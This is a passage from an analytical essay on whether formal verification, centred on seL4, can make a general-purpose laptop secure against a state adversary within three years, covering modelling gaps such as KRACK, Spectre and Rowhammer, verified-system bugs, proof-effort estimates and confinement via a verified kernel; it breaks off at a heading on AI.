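When the seL4 Foundation announced that the isolation proof for 64-bit Arm was complete, it noted that the result holds "under the assumptions listed here". Premise 3, that a proof covers only what it models, is about such assumptions.

Let M again be the set of attacks that the task allows, and let N be the set of attacks that the mathematical model behind a proof can express. The theorem covers N, so the team has its guarantee only if M ⊆ N. The task defines M by what the adversary may do, whichever component an attack exploits, so an attack through the processor or the memory chips counts against the team just as much as one through a mistake in the kernel.

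### Two correct proofs and a broken protocol

The WPA2 protocol has protected most Wi-Fi traffic since the mid-2000s. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, called the "four-way handshake", and the two use these messages and the password to derive a fresh encryption key. In 2005 researchers analysed the handshake and concluded that the key stays secret even if an attacker tampers with the messages and replays them. Other proofs show that the encryption itself is secure, provided the sender never reuses a nonce (a number meant for a single use) with the same key. In WPA2 the nonce is a packet counter that restarts whenever the laptop installs a key. The cryptographer Matthew Green discusses both results in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) and thinks the handshake proof is correct.

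Even so, Vanhoef and Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) that an attacker within radio range could read traffic encrypted with WPA2. Wireless networks lose messages, so the standard lets the access point repeat the third message of the handshake if it receives no reply. A laptop that received the message twice installed the same key twice, and each installation reset the packet counter to its starting value. The attacker only had to block the reply to make the laptop encrypt new packets with counter values it had already used.

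The key and the counter together determine a string *k* of random-looking bits, which the laptop combines with the message *m* to get the ciphertext *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ means adding bit by bit without carrying. If the laptop encrypts two messages with the same key and counter, both use the same *k*, so *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂. Because *k* cancels out, anyone who has both ciphertexts and can guess one message can read the other.

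The attack, known as KRACK, refuted neither theorem. The key stayed secret, as the 2005 analysis had proved, and the encryption was secure as long as no nonce repeated. But nobody had proved that nonces would never repeat, because the model of the handshake left out when a device installs the key. Vanhoef (2017) said in a talk that the handshake and the encryption had each been proved secure, but not the combination of the two.

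Defenders of formal methods can answer that the remedy is a wider model. WPA2 needed one, because in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both their own suggested fix and the slightly different one in the official standard. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) presented the first model detailed enough to contain the attacks. The model lets the attacker exploit repeated nonces, and it includes a power-saving mode that looks irrelevant to security but had made some of the later attacks possible. Without the patches, the model reproduces the attacks. With certain patches, an automated prover shows that the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides.

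This took fifteen years from the first proof sketches, for one protocol in a standard of more than three thousand pages. The result also applies only to the design, not to any vendor's code. In 2021 Vanhoef published more Wi-Fi flaws, in how devices split and join packets, a mechanism that Cremers and colleagues do not list.

seL4 has a gap of a similar kind between what its users expect and what its developers have proved. Programmers learn from the reference manual what each kernel call does. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, points out that nobody had proved that the abstract specification satisfies the manual's descriptions, written as Hoare triples. The difficult calls are those that wait for another program, because any number of unrelated kernel calls can happen before they return. Sison found no earlier kernel project that had proved such triples for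 calls of this kind. In July 2026 his group's proofs were almost complete for a few of them.

### Leaks through time

A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When a password manager runs, its data pushes out some of what a game had stored there, so some of the game's memory becomes slow to read. The game can use the pattern of slow reads to determine which parts of memory the password manager used, and sometimes this depends on a secret.

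Spectre and Meltdown, which became public in January 2018, made such leaks much more serious. Modern processors guess what a program will do next and run ahead on that guess. If the guess is wrong, they discard the results but don't undo the changes to the cache. With Meltdown, the processor could run ahead using kernel memory that the program had no right to read, leaving a trace of the contents in the cache. Spectre used wrong guesses to make harmless code access secrets, which also left traces in the cache. Cryptographers had for years written code whose running time did not depend on the key, and *Granite* (2026), a paper on proofs about processors, describes how the surge of attacks after 2018 invalidated the assumptions behind that practice.

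The confidentiality proof for seL4 doesn't rule out leaks through timing, because the verification "has no concept of time", as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) puts it. In the proof's version of noninterference, whether two states look alike to a user depends only on the contents of memory and registers. Two states with the same contents therefore count as alike even if the next instruction would take longer in one than in the other.

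In *Time Protection*, Ge (2018) proposed making the kernel responsible for time protection as well as memory protection, and built a version of seL4 that does so. The kernel splits the large caches between security domains by giving each domain memory that maps to its own part of the cache. It can't split the small caches and prediction tables inside the processor core, so it resets them whenever it switches domains. The reset may take longer if the last program left more to clean up, so the kernel waits out the worst-case reset time before running the next program.

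This needs hardware that can reset everything, and the Intel-type and Arm processors Ge tested could not. Some of their prediction tables had no reset, and the kernel could not always switch them off. Researchers at ETH Zürich have since added a suitable instruction to an open-source RISC-V processor. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) report in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* that the instruction added 0.4% to the chip's area and closed all the known leaks of this kind on that processor. By 2026 the same family of designs also had a large cache that the kernel could divide flexibly and reset one part at a time.

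A patient attacker can use even a small leak. In one experiment, Buckley and colleagues measured a channel of 9.6 thousandths of a bit per use when two domains shared one copy of the kernel. At that rate, two cooperating programs would need at least about 100 uses to send one bit and about 27,000 to send a 256-bit key, which is feasible for a computer. When each domain had its own copy of the kernel, the measurement fell to 0.1 thousandths of a bit, the level of statistical noise.

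Measurements like these cannot establish that no leak remains, so the group is also working on a proof. The obstacle is that the state of a cache depends on the exact order in which the processor touches memory. Manufacturers keep this order unspecified, and fast processors rearrange instructions as they go. Buckley and colleagues therefore gave up on knowing the order. They record a set of *touched addresses* TA, which contains every address that a domain might touch and possibly some that it won't. Their theorem says that if

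TA ⊆ the addresses that belong to the domain,

and the hardware meets stated requirements, then no sequence of reads and writes within TA, in any order, can affect the timing that another domain observes. What remains is to prove the condition on TA for seL4 itself, down to the C code.

The attempt has already exposed one mistake. The earlier version of seL4 loaded some shared kernel data into the cache before each switch, to put the cache in the same state every time. When Buckley and colleagues tried to formalise this defence, they found that it failed, because no series of ordinary memory accesses can guarantee the same cache state unless one knows the processor's rule for choosing what to evict.

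Progress has been slow. A three-year grant funded the verification from 2019 to 2021, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*, but the work was still under way in September 2026 (Sison 2026, *Where are we with Time Protection?*). The group first planned to add TA to the abstract specification, but this would have broken existing proofs in more than 685 places besides those it had already repaired. The theorem also assumes a single processor core and domains that never communicate, restrictions that few laptop buyers would accept.

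The processor can have a proof of its own. *Granite* uses a "leakage contract", which lists the events that may influence timing, such as the addresses a program reads and the outcomes of its branches. The hardware designers prove that nothing else affects timing, and programmers make sure that the listed events never depend on a secret. This could replace vague trust in the hardware with two definite obligations, but it requires access to the processor's design, which Intel and AMD don't publish. An open instruction set doesn't make a chip safe by itself, either. *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors* (2025) ran a benchmark on three commercial RISC-V cores and found 65.9% of the listed vulnerabilities on all three cores and 6.8% on none.

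### Memory that changes by itself

The proof about the copying routine included the claim that no memory outside the buffer changes. That claim followed from the rule that a byte of memory keeps its value until some instruction writes to it, which is so basic that it was left out of the proof.

In 2014 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that repeatedly reading one row of an ordinary memory chip can flip bits in the next row, because the cells are so small and close together that the reads disturb the charge in nearby cells. This effect, called Rowhammer, occurred in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later Google's security researchers used it to give an ordinary program control of a Linux machine. A perfect kernel would not have helped, because the attack changes data the kernel relies on without making any forbidden request.

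Manufacturers responded with error-correcting memory and with chips that refresh the rows next to a busy one. These measures make flips rarer, but they are not based on a proof that flips cannot occur. In 2025 a team from ETH Zürich and Google flipped bits on all 15 current-generation DDR5 modules it tested, which came from one large manufacturer.

Devices can change memory too. For speed, a Wi-Fi or graphics card writes incoming data straight into the computer's main memory, without involving the processor. An attacker who has taken over a Wi-Fi card by radio may therefore be able to overwrite the kernel. The usual defence is an IOMMU, hardware that checks each device's memory accesses against a table of permissions. But the kernel has to fill in that table correctly, and in 2019 researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere found that Windows, macOS, Linux and FreeBSD all left gaps that a malicious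 device could use. Proving that a kernel fills in the table correctly would be an ordinary extension of the existing proofs, and this is probably the easiest of the hardware assumptions to remove.

### Compilers, provers and Thompson's argument

Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, asked in his 1984 Turing Award lecture how far anyone can trust a program they did not write entirely themselves. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler's source code so that the compiler adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone reading that source code would notice the change, so the attacker adds a second one that makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles itself. Once the altered compiler is built, the attacker can delete both changes from the source. Anyone who then uses that compiler to compile the clean source gets another compromised compiler, and reading the source code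 will not reveal the problem.

A simpler form of this happened in 2015, when doctored copies of Apple's development tools circulated in China and programmers who used them released infected apps without knowing it.

David A. Wheeler developed a good technical reply called *diverse double-compiling*. Let *s* be the source code of the suspect compiler A, let T be an independently developed compiler, and write T(*s*) for the program that T produces from *s*. The first step is to make X = T(*s*). If A hasn't been tampered with, X and A should behave the same way because both come from *s*, although their bits will differ because different compilers made them. Given the same input, they should then produce the same output, so X(*s*) and A(*s*) should match bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's trick and T doesn't, the outputs will differ. T may be slow or have many other faults, as long as it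 compiles *s* correctly and doesn't contain the same trick. To avoid detection, an attacker would therefore have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in matching ways.

It needs compilers that always give the same output for the same input. The reproducible-builds movement tries to achieve this for whole operating systems, so that anyone can compile the published source and check that the result exactly matches the files the vendor distributes.

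For seL4, comparing the binary with the C code already catches a compiler that adds behavior that isn't in the source. We still have to trust the solvers, Isabelle and the computers that run them. Every theorem Isabelle accepts must pass through a core program that is small enough to inspect. Other people can also write a second checker and run it on different hardware. These checks don't entirely remove the need to trust the tools, but an attacker would have to subvert several independent ones without being noticed, and I expect most attackers would find an easier way in.

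### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied where verified software fails. Over more than eight months, they found 16 bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several computers.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
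|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified program to the network and the disk | 11 | A server assumed that one read from the network returns a complete request, and failed when part of it arrived later |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool overlooked the message that the prover had crashed, and reported that every program had passed |
| Specifications and tests | 2 | Changing seven lines switched off the removal of duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification |

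Several of these bugs would matter to an attacker. In Verdi, a client could disguise several commands as one, because the connecting code separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not escape those characters inside a command. A Verdi server could also crash when code generated from the verified program ran out of stack memory. The proof did not model how much memory the program would need.

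Yet Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, although they searched for them specifically. A single year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs out of 555. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users. But the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still impressive, and their explanation is plausible. A verified component can fail only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier contains a second mistake that hides that particular one.

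The edges were also small, typically a few hundred lines of code and specifications, and simple tests aimed at them could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code. This suggests that a team can shrink the edge by proving more, and test what is left much more thoroughly than it could test a whole system.

The study does not support verifying only the design. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes bugs in programs that implement Raft, a protocol with a published formal specification. Antithesis sells software testing and has an interest in finding such bugs, but its explanation is the same as for KRACK: the programmers' assumptions differed from the verified model.

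### Contributors, suppliers and secret keys

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz, a compression library included in nearly every Linux system, and found a backdoor for anyone with a particular secret key. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had put it there. Jia Tan had supplied useful patches for more than two years, and an overworked maintainer had given Jia Tan the authority to publish new versions. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name. Most users were safe only because Freund found the backdoor before the main distributions had adopted the new versions.

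Reproducible builds would not have been enough, because they show that a program matches its published source package, and here the package itself contained a malicious build instruction. That instruction was missing from the public development history, so comparing the package with the history would have exposed it.

Formal proofs are a strong defence against a dishonest contributor. A checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, so a stranger can contribute code to a verified kernel without anyone having to judge their character. Jia Tan, the contributor who put a backdoor in the xz compression library, would have had to weaken the specification or add a false assumption, and reviewers can concentrate on those two places. However, the protection covers only the verified part of the system, and a compression library on a laptop would almost certainly be outside it.

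Somebody also has to sign the updates. In 2013 an American court ordered the encrypted email service Lavabit to hand over the private key that protected all its users' connections. Its owner eventually complied and closed the service. The threat model excludes coercion of the laptop's owner but not of the vendor, and a state intelligence service has many ways to apply pressure, including bribing an employee. A vendor can require signatures from several people in different countries and publish a log of every update, so that others could see a version made for one victim. The adversary then has to corrupt more people and risks exposure. But the log reveals an attack only once the bad update exists, and a single successful attack is enough to fail the three-year task.

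### Does the weak point merely move?

A proof is still useful if the weak point it leaves is much smaller than the old one, even though a capable attacker may get around it, as the KRACK attack got around two. A buffer overflow in the Wi-Fi driver can be anywhere in thousands of lines, and an attacker can find a new one after every repair. A correct proof rules out all buffer overflows in the code it covers. The attacker must then find a fault in the hardware, at the edges of the proof or among the people involved, which is harder for most attackers.

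The evidence mostly supports the view that a security proof leaves only a short list of assumptions to defend, but each assumption can be very large. "The hardware works correctly" covers billions of transistors, and Spectre, Meltdown and Rowhammer all exploited cases where this was false. The assumptions must also all hold at once. If there are ten independent assumptions and the team is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 60% sure of them all (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). To be 99% sure of them all, it would need to be 99.9% sure of each. That would be a great improvement on Linux, but it still wouldn't guarantee security against an adversary with the resources to examine every assumption.

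### Whether the list can be complete

Some of the assumptions behind a security proof can certainly be listed in full. Every formal proof starts from stated axioms and definitions, and a proof assistant can print all the ones a theorem uses, so no premise within the logic stays hidden.

But M ⊆ N compares attacks in the world with attacks in a model, and no theorem inside the model can establish it. A model of memory as a table of addresses and values cannot represent neighbouring rows disturbing each other, so before 2014 nobody working with such a model would have come across the assumption that they don't. Listing what the model leaves out is not enough either. Buckley and colleagues exclude leaks through heat, power consumption, radio and sound, because using them generally requires the attacker to be near the machine. This is usually reasonable, but in 2022 researchers showed that some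 processors change speed according to the power they draw, which depends on the data. In their attack, called Hertzbleed, a distant attacker could learn about power consumption from response times alone and extract a key from code that cryptographers had written to run in constant time.

The best answer to this is to close whole categories of attack instead of listing attacks one by one. The RISC-V reset instruction clears all the hidden state in the core, including parts that nobody has yet learned to exploit, and the proof about touched addresses covers every order of access without predicting which one will occur. These methods require far less foresight from designers, but they still depend on a boundary. The reset must reach everything that affects timing, and nothing outside the boundary may carry a signal. Physical separation gives a stronger boundary, since two computers in different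 shielded rooms share very little, but it isn't possible for a laptop that runs its owner's banking app and a stranger's game on the same chip.

There isn't even a rough model for people. We can specify that three of five signatories must approve an update, but we can't say what an attacker could persuade them to do if it understood them better than they understand each other.

So even if the system had no usable flaw and the list happened to be complete, the team could not know on the last day that it was complete. Its only evidence would be the absence of counterexamples, and past counterexamples took a long time to appear. The WPA2 handshake was 14 years old when KRACK broke it. Processors in personal computers had been executing instructions speculatively since the mid-1990s, more than twenty years before Spectre. Human researchers took that long to find these flaws, but their pace is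 a poor guide to how long a more skilled attacker would take.

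## Whether the work fits into three years

Premise 4 is that proving a large operating system secure takes longer than three years. This is a claim about labour, so one can check it against the time earlier projects took and the effort seL4's developers recorded.

### Highly secure systems since 1970

In 1970 a task force led by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation advised the US Defense Department on computers that many people use at once. It thought such a computer could protect secret files if everyone with access had a security clearance. If uncleared people also had access, the task force advised against keeping secrets on the computer unless its owner could accept a significant risk of disclosure.

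The armed forces therefore ran each computer at a single level of secrecy and bought more computers than they would otherwise have needed. In a 1972 report written by James P. Anderson, a panel estimated that this practice might cost the Air Force alone $100 million a year. The panel also proposed the reference monitor, a part of the system that checks every access to data by any program. No program may bypass or tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to establish that it is correct. seL4 descends from this idea.

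The Air Force hoped to use Multics, whose designers had made security a main goal from the start in 1965. Two Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, tested the system by attacking it, and in 1974 they reported that it was "not certifiably secure". *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) recounts that they had planted a harmless back door in the development system at MIT, and that the manufacturer, Honeywell, delivered it to the Pentagon with the rest of the software. They hinted at the back door in their report, but nobody found it until about a year after publication. They also described the self-reproducing compiler attack that Ken Thompson made famous ten years later.

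A project to rebuild Multics around a small, verifiable kernel followed. The Air Force stopped it in August 1976, although Karger and Schell considered it successful and cheap. Ordinary Multics, with better access controls, received a government rating of B2 in 1985, twenty years after its design began. B2 was the third-highest class, and even the highest, A1, required a proof about the design but not about the code.

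Digital Equipment Corporation aimed for A1 with its VAX security kernel, which ran several ordinary operating systems on one computer and kept them apart. Work began in 1981. By the end of the decade the kernel ran well enough for customers to test it, but Digital cancelled the project in 1990 before selling any copies, largely because it expected too few buyers.

These dates support the premise less strongly than they seem to. The Air Force withdrew its money and Digital lost faith in the market, but neither has to happen to a team whose sponsor really wants the result. Karger and Schell thought the technology had long been good enough and that vendors just didn't use it. But the VAX kernel took most of a decade, even though it was small by today's standards and nobody proved its code. Systems have grown enormously since then. In 2002, the module that added SELinux's security checks and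 an example policy to Linux was already more than 2.5 times the size of the entire 1973 Multics kernel.

### Microsoft and Apple

In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to put security ahead of new features. The Windows developers stopped their other work, and about 8,500 people took security training and then searched the code for flaws. Microsoft had planned a month for this, but it took about two and cost more than $100 million. The effort did improve Windows. Microsoft later counted far fewer serious flaws in Windows Server 2003, released that April, than in its predecessor. But the review had missed a buffer overflow, a very familiar kind of flaw, that let attackers take over the new system from the network. Microsoft had to repair it in July 2003, and in August the Blaster worm used it to infect older versions of Windows all over the world.

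Apple took longer, about five years, even with the advantage of designing its own chips. It introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. The processor gives every 16-byte block of memory a tag, a number from 0 to 15, and every pointer carries the tag of the memory it may use. If the tags differ, the processor stops the access. The 2,000-byte buffer in the Wi-Fi driver described earlier fills exactly 125 blocks, so byte 2,001 of an overlong packet would land in a block with a different tag, and the phone would restart before the attacker had overwritten anything.

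Tags don't help against a mistake that stays inside one buffer, or against code that gives the wrong user permission to read a file. They also have to stay secret. In 2024 researchers demonstrated an attack called TikTag, which used speculative execution to discover the tags on phones with Arm's existing version of the scheme, usually within seconds. Apple designed its own version to prevent such leaks and had its in-house attackers test it throughout development. The company claims that exploits have become much more difficult and expensive, but not that they are impossible. Apple is one of the world's richest companies, and it spent five years dealing with one family of flaws without attempting a proof.

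### Scaling up from seL4

The design of seL4 and its correctness proof took from April 2005 to July 2009, as Klein (2014) reports. Even this small kernel would have missed a three-year deadline by more than a year, although writing it took only 2.2 person-years. The confidentiality proof followed in November 2012. An average of about five people worked on the correctness proof at any time, so a larger team might have finished sooner.

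The simplest way to estimate the work for a large system is to assume that every line costs the same. If 20 person-years bought 8,700 lines, then 40 million lines need

20 × 40,000,000 / 8,700 ≈ 92,000 person-years,

or about 31,000 proof engineers for three years.

This is too high in some respects, because comments and blank lines need no proof and a second project could reuse some of seL4's tools and experience. The table shows the effect of these corrections, using the line counts and labour figures given earlier.

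| Assumption | Person-years | Proof engineers for three years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million lines at 20 person-years per 8,700 | 92,000 | 31,000 |
| Only the 31.4 million lines that are code | 72,000 | 24,000 |
| The same, without the cost of tools (11 person-years) | 40,000 | 13,000 |
| The same, at the estimate for a second kernel (6 person-years) | 22,000 | 7,200 |

Other corrections raise the estimate. The 20 person-years don't include seL4's security theorems, which took another 4.1, or the check of the binary, which took about 2. Linux also runs on many processor cores at once, and its developers never restricted themselves to code that is easy to reason about. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, the proof for Linux would be about 850 million lines long. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) counted 1.4 million lines in the whole Archive of Formal Proofs,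 the main public library of Isabelle proofs.

The cost in money looks less forbidding. In a 2026 online discussion, someone estimated that rebuilding Linux to seL4's standard would cost about $16 billion, based on 40 million lines at $400 each. The same person put the core of a complete Linux system, with its libraries and basic programs, at 250 million lines, which would cost about $100 billion, and called the whole method extremely naive. The price per line is roughly right. Klein gives $362 for seL4, including writing the code, and $127 for a second kernel, so 40 million lines would cost between $5 billion and $14.5 billion. A large government could pay that, but it could not hire tens of thousands of proof engineers if they don't exist. The $16 billion estimate is also not separate evidence about feasibility, because it converts the same 20 person-years into dollars and makes the same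 assumption that every line costs the same.

The earlier comparison with conventional certification also needs correcting. Klein calls the 2009 paper's figure of $10,000 a line for certification an embarrassing typing error. The correct figure is $1,000 a line, or $8.7 million in total, which Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* also gives. Certification would therefore cost nearly three times as much as the proof, rather than nearly thirty times.

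### Whether cost grows faster than size

The assumption that every line takes the same effort to verify is probably too generous to the team. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) examined 15,018 lemmas (the intermediate theorems that make up a large proof) from seL4 and two other projects. They counted the different definitions each lemma's statement depends on and found that proof length grows with the square of that number, so a statement that depends on twice as many definitions needs a proof about four times as long.

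One reason is that the parts of a program interact. If a kernel has 10 data structures and an operation on any one might disturb any other, there are 90 possible disturbances to rule out. With 20 data structures, there are 380.

Klein and colleagues combine this result with two others from the same group: the effort of writing a proof is proportional to its length, and the length of a specification is proportional to the length of the code. Together the three suggest that effort grows with the square of the size of the program. Linux is about 4,600 times as large as seL4, so on this rule a single proof about all of it would need

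20 × 4,600² ≈ 420 million person-years.

Nobody should take this number literally, because it extends the rule to sizes thousands of times larger than any that have been measured. The relation is also clear only after one removes from each statement the details that its proof never uses, and its steepness varies a great deal between projects. A later study of about 200 proofs in the Archive found a good fit for only about 50, though these included many of the proofs about software.

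Good design can avoid most of the growth. If a program of size *N* costs *aN*² to prove as one piece, then dividing it into *k* equal, independent pieces costs

*k* × *a*(*N*/*k*)² = *aN*²/*k*.

With 4,600 pieces the size of seL4, the total falls back to 92,000 person-years. This holds only if each piece has a short specification that proofs about other pieces can use without referring to its code, and it excludes the proof that the pieces fit together. Linux's developers have spent 35 years letting its parts share data for speed. The team would have to separate those parts first, which would amount to writing a new system.

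### Why more people do not replace time

Suppose that a sponsor can find any number of proof engineers. Some of the work still has to happen in sequence, and the total time is

*T* = *s* + *w*/*n*,

where *s* is the time for the work that cannot be shared out, *w* is the divisible work in person-years and *n* is the number of staff. With *w* at 92,000 and *s* at zero, finishing in three years takes 31,000 people. If *s* is one year, it takes 46,000, and if *s* is two years, 92,000. If *s* is three years or more, no number of people is enough.

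Nobody knows *s* for a system of this size, but the seL4 project shows some of what contributes to it. The specification has to come before the proofs that refer to it. seL4's abstract specification took only four person-months, but the first proof then forced about 500 changes to the project's two specifications, and about half of those changes corrected real mistakes in the algorithms or the design. People writing a specification learn what it should contain partly by failing to prove things about it, and every change can affect work that others have already finished.

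The invariants are another obstacle to dividing the work, because an engineer who needs a new one must show that nobody else's code breaks it. Klein reports that 80% of the effort in the first proof went into establishing invariants and 20% into showing that the two specifications correspond. When the developers added interrupts and a full memory system, repairing and extending the proof took 32% as much time as all the earlier work on it. The last month or so of the confidentiality proof went into joining the results about individual kernel calls into one theorem about the system.

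Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's large 1960s operating system OS/360, described the general problem in *The Mythical Man-Month* in 1975. Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The people already doing the work have to stop to teach the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to consult. Five people form 10 pairs, while 31,000 form about 480 million. Brooks himself called the law an outrageous oversimplification. It also concerns people who join late, whereas this team could hire on the first day, and managers could organize the work so that most pairs would not need to consult each other.

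A simple formula shows how much the coordination matters even so. Suppose that each additional person delays the whole project by a small amount *c*, because of questions, training and broken proofs. Then

*T* = *s* + *w*/*n* + *cn*.

More staff makes the middle term smaller and the last term larger. Their sum reaches its minimum, 2√(*wc*), when *n* = √(*w*/*c*). If *w* is 92,000 person-years and each person delays the project by one working hour, the best team size is about 13,600 people, and they need more than 13 years even if *s* is zero. To finish in three years, each person must delay the project by less than about three minutes in total. With the lowest estimate in the table, 22,000 person-years, the limit is about twelve minutes. Dividing people into teams that rarely need to communicate would reduce *c*, but only if the system can be divided in the same way.

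The team would also have to train most of its proof engineers. Suppose it starts with 500 experienced engineers, and each can train three more in a year, who can then do the same. The team would have 2,000 engineers after one year, 8,000 after two and 32,000 after three, so it would reach the size it needed only at the deadline.

Meanwhile, the code would keep changing. With seL4, a small local optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. If all 19,671 commits in the merge window for Linux 7.4 were this easy, verifying them would take about 220 person-years. A new version of Linux appears every nine or ten weeks, so keeping up would take more than a thousand proof engineers. Many commits are smaller than a day's work, but a few would break invariants throughout the system. Redesigning seL4's scheduler alone led to nine person-months of proof work.

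Freezing the code avoids this problem, but the proof would still require changes to it. Verifying seL4's C code led to 54 changes that made the proof easier, on top of fixes for the 144 defects mentioned earlier. In total, that is about one change for every 44 lines. At that rate Linux would need about 700,000 changes. Linux should have fewer defects per line, because it has had far more testing than seL4 had at that stage, but it would need more changes to make the proof easier, because its code wasn't written to be verified.

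As long as people write the proofs, premise 4 holds by a wide margin for a system the size of Linux. Even in the most favourable row of the table, the project needs thousands of specialists from the first day, no sequential work and almost no coordination. AI tools could reduce *w* far more than reorganising the staff could.

### Proving less

A team could avoid most of this work by proving a weaker property about the whole system. Verve, a small research system that Microsoft completed in 2010, has a machine-checked proof of memory safety and type safety. Roughly, this means that no code can write outside its buffers or treat one kind of data as another. Two people designed, wrote and verified Verve in about nine person-months. Automatic tools did most of the proving, since the property is much simpler than full correctness. The rest of the system is written in C#, a programming language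 whose rules exclude such errors.

Microsoft has said that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixes are memory-safety errors, so a large system built this way would be a great improvement. But the other 30% would remain, and an attacker needs only one of them. Verve also supported very little hardware.

The better reply to premise 4 is to prove a small kernel and confine everything else. The team doesn't need to prove the graphics driver correct if a proved kernel guarantees that the driver cannot touch anything important. Linux, flaws included, can then run as a guest inside a virtual machine (a software imitation of a separate computer), so the owner keeps the old programs. Premise 4 would then rest on the wrong quantity, because the team would have to count only the lines its guarantee depends on, not all the lines on the machine.

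This has worked outside the laboratory. From 2012 the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). It hired a red team of professional attackers, who took control of an ordinary quadcopter with little difficulty. The researchers then rewrote the quadcopter's flight software in a language that prevents memory errors, and proved selected properties of the parts that handle messages from outside. After that, the red team had six weeks and access to the source code, but failed to break in.

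Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot, was a harder case because it needed existing and proprietary software. Its mission computer used seL4 to separate flight planning from a virtual machine running Linux. Klein and colleagues report that the red team started with complete control of that Linux system, as if an earlier attack had succeeded, and still could not break out or affect the rest of the computer. The same team had successfully attacked the original versions of the test vehicles.

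These reports come from people who took part in the programme, and Klein and colleagues themselves say that the result does not prove security. The red team also had only weeks. Still, the result is good evidence that confinement works on a real machine, because the test began at the point where an ordinary system would already have been compromised.

### What confinement protects on a laptop

Suppose the laptop's owner keeps banking, work and games in three separate virtual machines. A malicious game can exploit any flaw in its own copy of Linux, read every file there and install any software. It still cannot read the banking files, because the kernel gives it no access to that memory. The Wi-Fi driver can also run in its own virtual machine. An attacker who takes it over by radio can then block or redirect traffic, but cannot read a properly encrypted connection to the bank.

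The difficult components are the ones all three machines share. The machines use the same screen and keyboard, and whatever draws the banking window can read the balance in it. The team can leave the graphics driver, which has millions of lines of code, outside the guarantee and accept that a flaw in it exposes everything on the screen. Or it can replace the driver with a simple one that only copies finished images to the display. This keeps the proof small but gives up fast graphics, which the owner needs for games and often for video calls. If the laptop has two graphics chips, dedicating one to the games machine helps.

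Confinement used to be slow, which gave early microkernels a poor reputation. The overhead is now modest. Sending a message through seL4's verified fast path takes 227 processor cycles, compared with 188 for the best unverified version. A network driver that handles 100,000 packets a second and exchanges two messages for each would use about 45 million cycles a second, or 1.5% of a 3 GHz processor core. The measurements come from an old Arm chip, so this is only a rough guide.

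Keeping secrets takes more of a computer's resources than keeping programs apart. Klein explains that the original scheduler let one program learn something about another from the order in which they ran, so the developers replaced it with one that gives each domain a turn on a fixed schedule. With four domains and equal turns, a game gets a quarter of the processor's time even if the other three domains have nothing to do. The theorem also requires device interrupts, the signals hardware sends when it needs the processor, to be turned off. Drivers must instead keep checking whether anything has arrived, which wastes time and battery power. Because the guarantee covers only a single core, a laptop with eight cores would also have to leave seven idle or run outside the guarantee.

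Huawei's HongMeng microkernel shows how commercial pressure acts on such a design. Huawei began work on it in 2016 and now uses it in phones. HongMeng can run existing Linux drivers in confined containers and offers programs the same interface as Linux, so compatibility is achievable with enough effort. But some services were too slow outside the kernel, and the design lets developers move them back in. Each service they move adds to the code that a proof would have to cover.

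### Whether this meets the task

The labour for a small kernel is manageable. Suppose that the kernel and everything else the separation depends on (a simple display driver, the keyboard, disk encryption, the program that checks updates) come to 100,000 lines. At 6 person-years per 8,700 lines, the proofs need about 69 person-years, or 23 people for three years. If effort grows with the square of the size and the team cannot divide the system at all, they need about 790 person-years, or about 260 people for three years. A large company could afford either team. The sequential work might still take too long, since the first proof of seL4 alone took more than four years, but the tools now exist and the estimate for a repeat is much lower. For this smaller goal, premise 4 may well be false.

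But the team would have changed the specification. The task is to build a laptop that does what Linux or Windows does now and whose security rules hold throughout. The small kernel guarantees only that one compartment cannot interfere with another. If the owner opens a malicious page in the same compartment as the bank's website, an attacker who finds a flaw in the browser can empty the account while the kernel's guarantee still holds. More compartments reduce the damage, but people buy general-purpose computers largely so that their programs can work together, and every file the owner moves between compartments is a possible route for an attack.

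A sensible owner would much rather have strong walls between compartments than wait for a perfect browser, so one could argue that the task is badly chosen. Such walls are the right thing to build, and HACMS built them. But a helicopter's computer has a short list of important functions, which its designers know in advance. A laptop's designers can't know this, because its owner decides every day what matters and where to put it.

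The three-year task specifies a leading state intelligence service as the adversary, which is a further difficulty. Klein and colleagues expect formal proof to eliminate nearly all known classes of software attack, but they add that the remaining attacks would be too expensive for anyone except "well-funded state actors", a group that includes this adversary.

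## What AI changes for attackers and defenders

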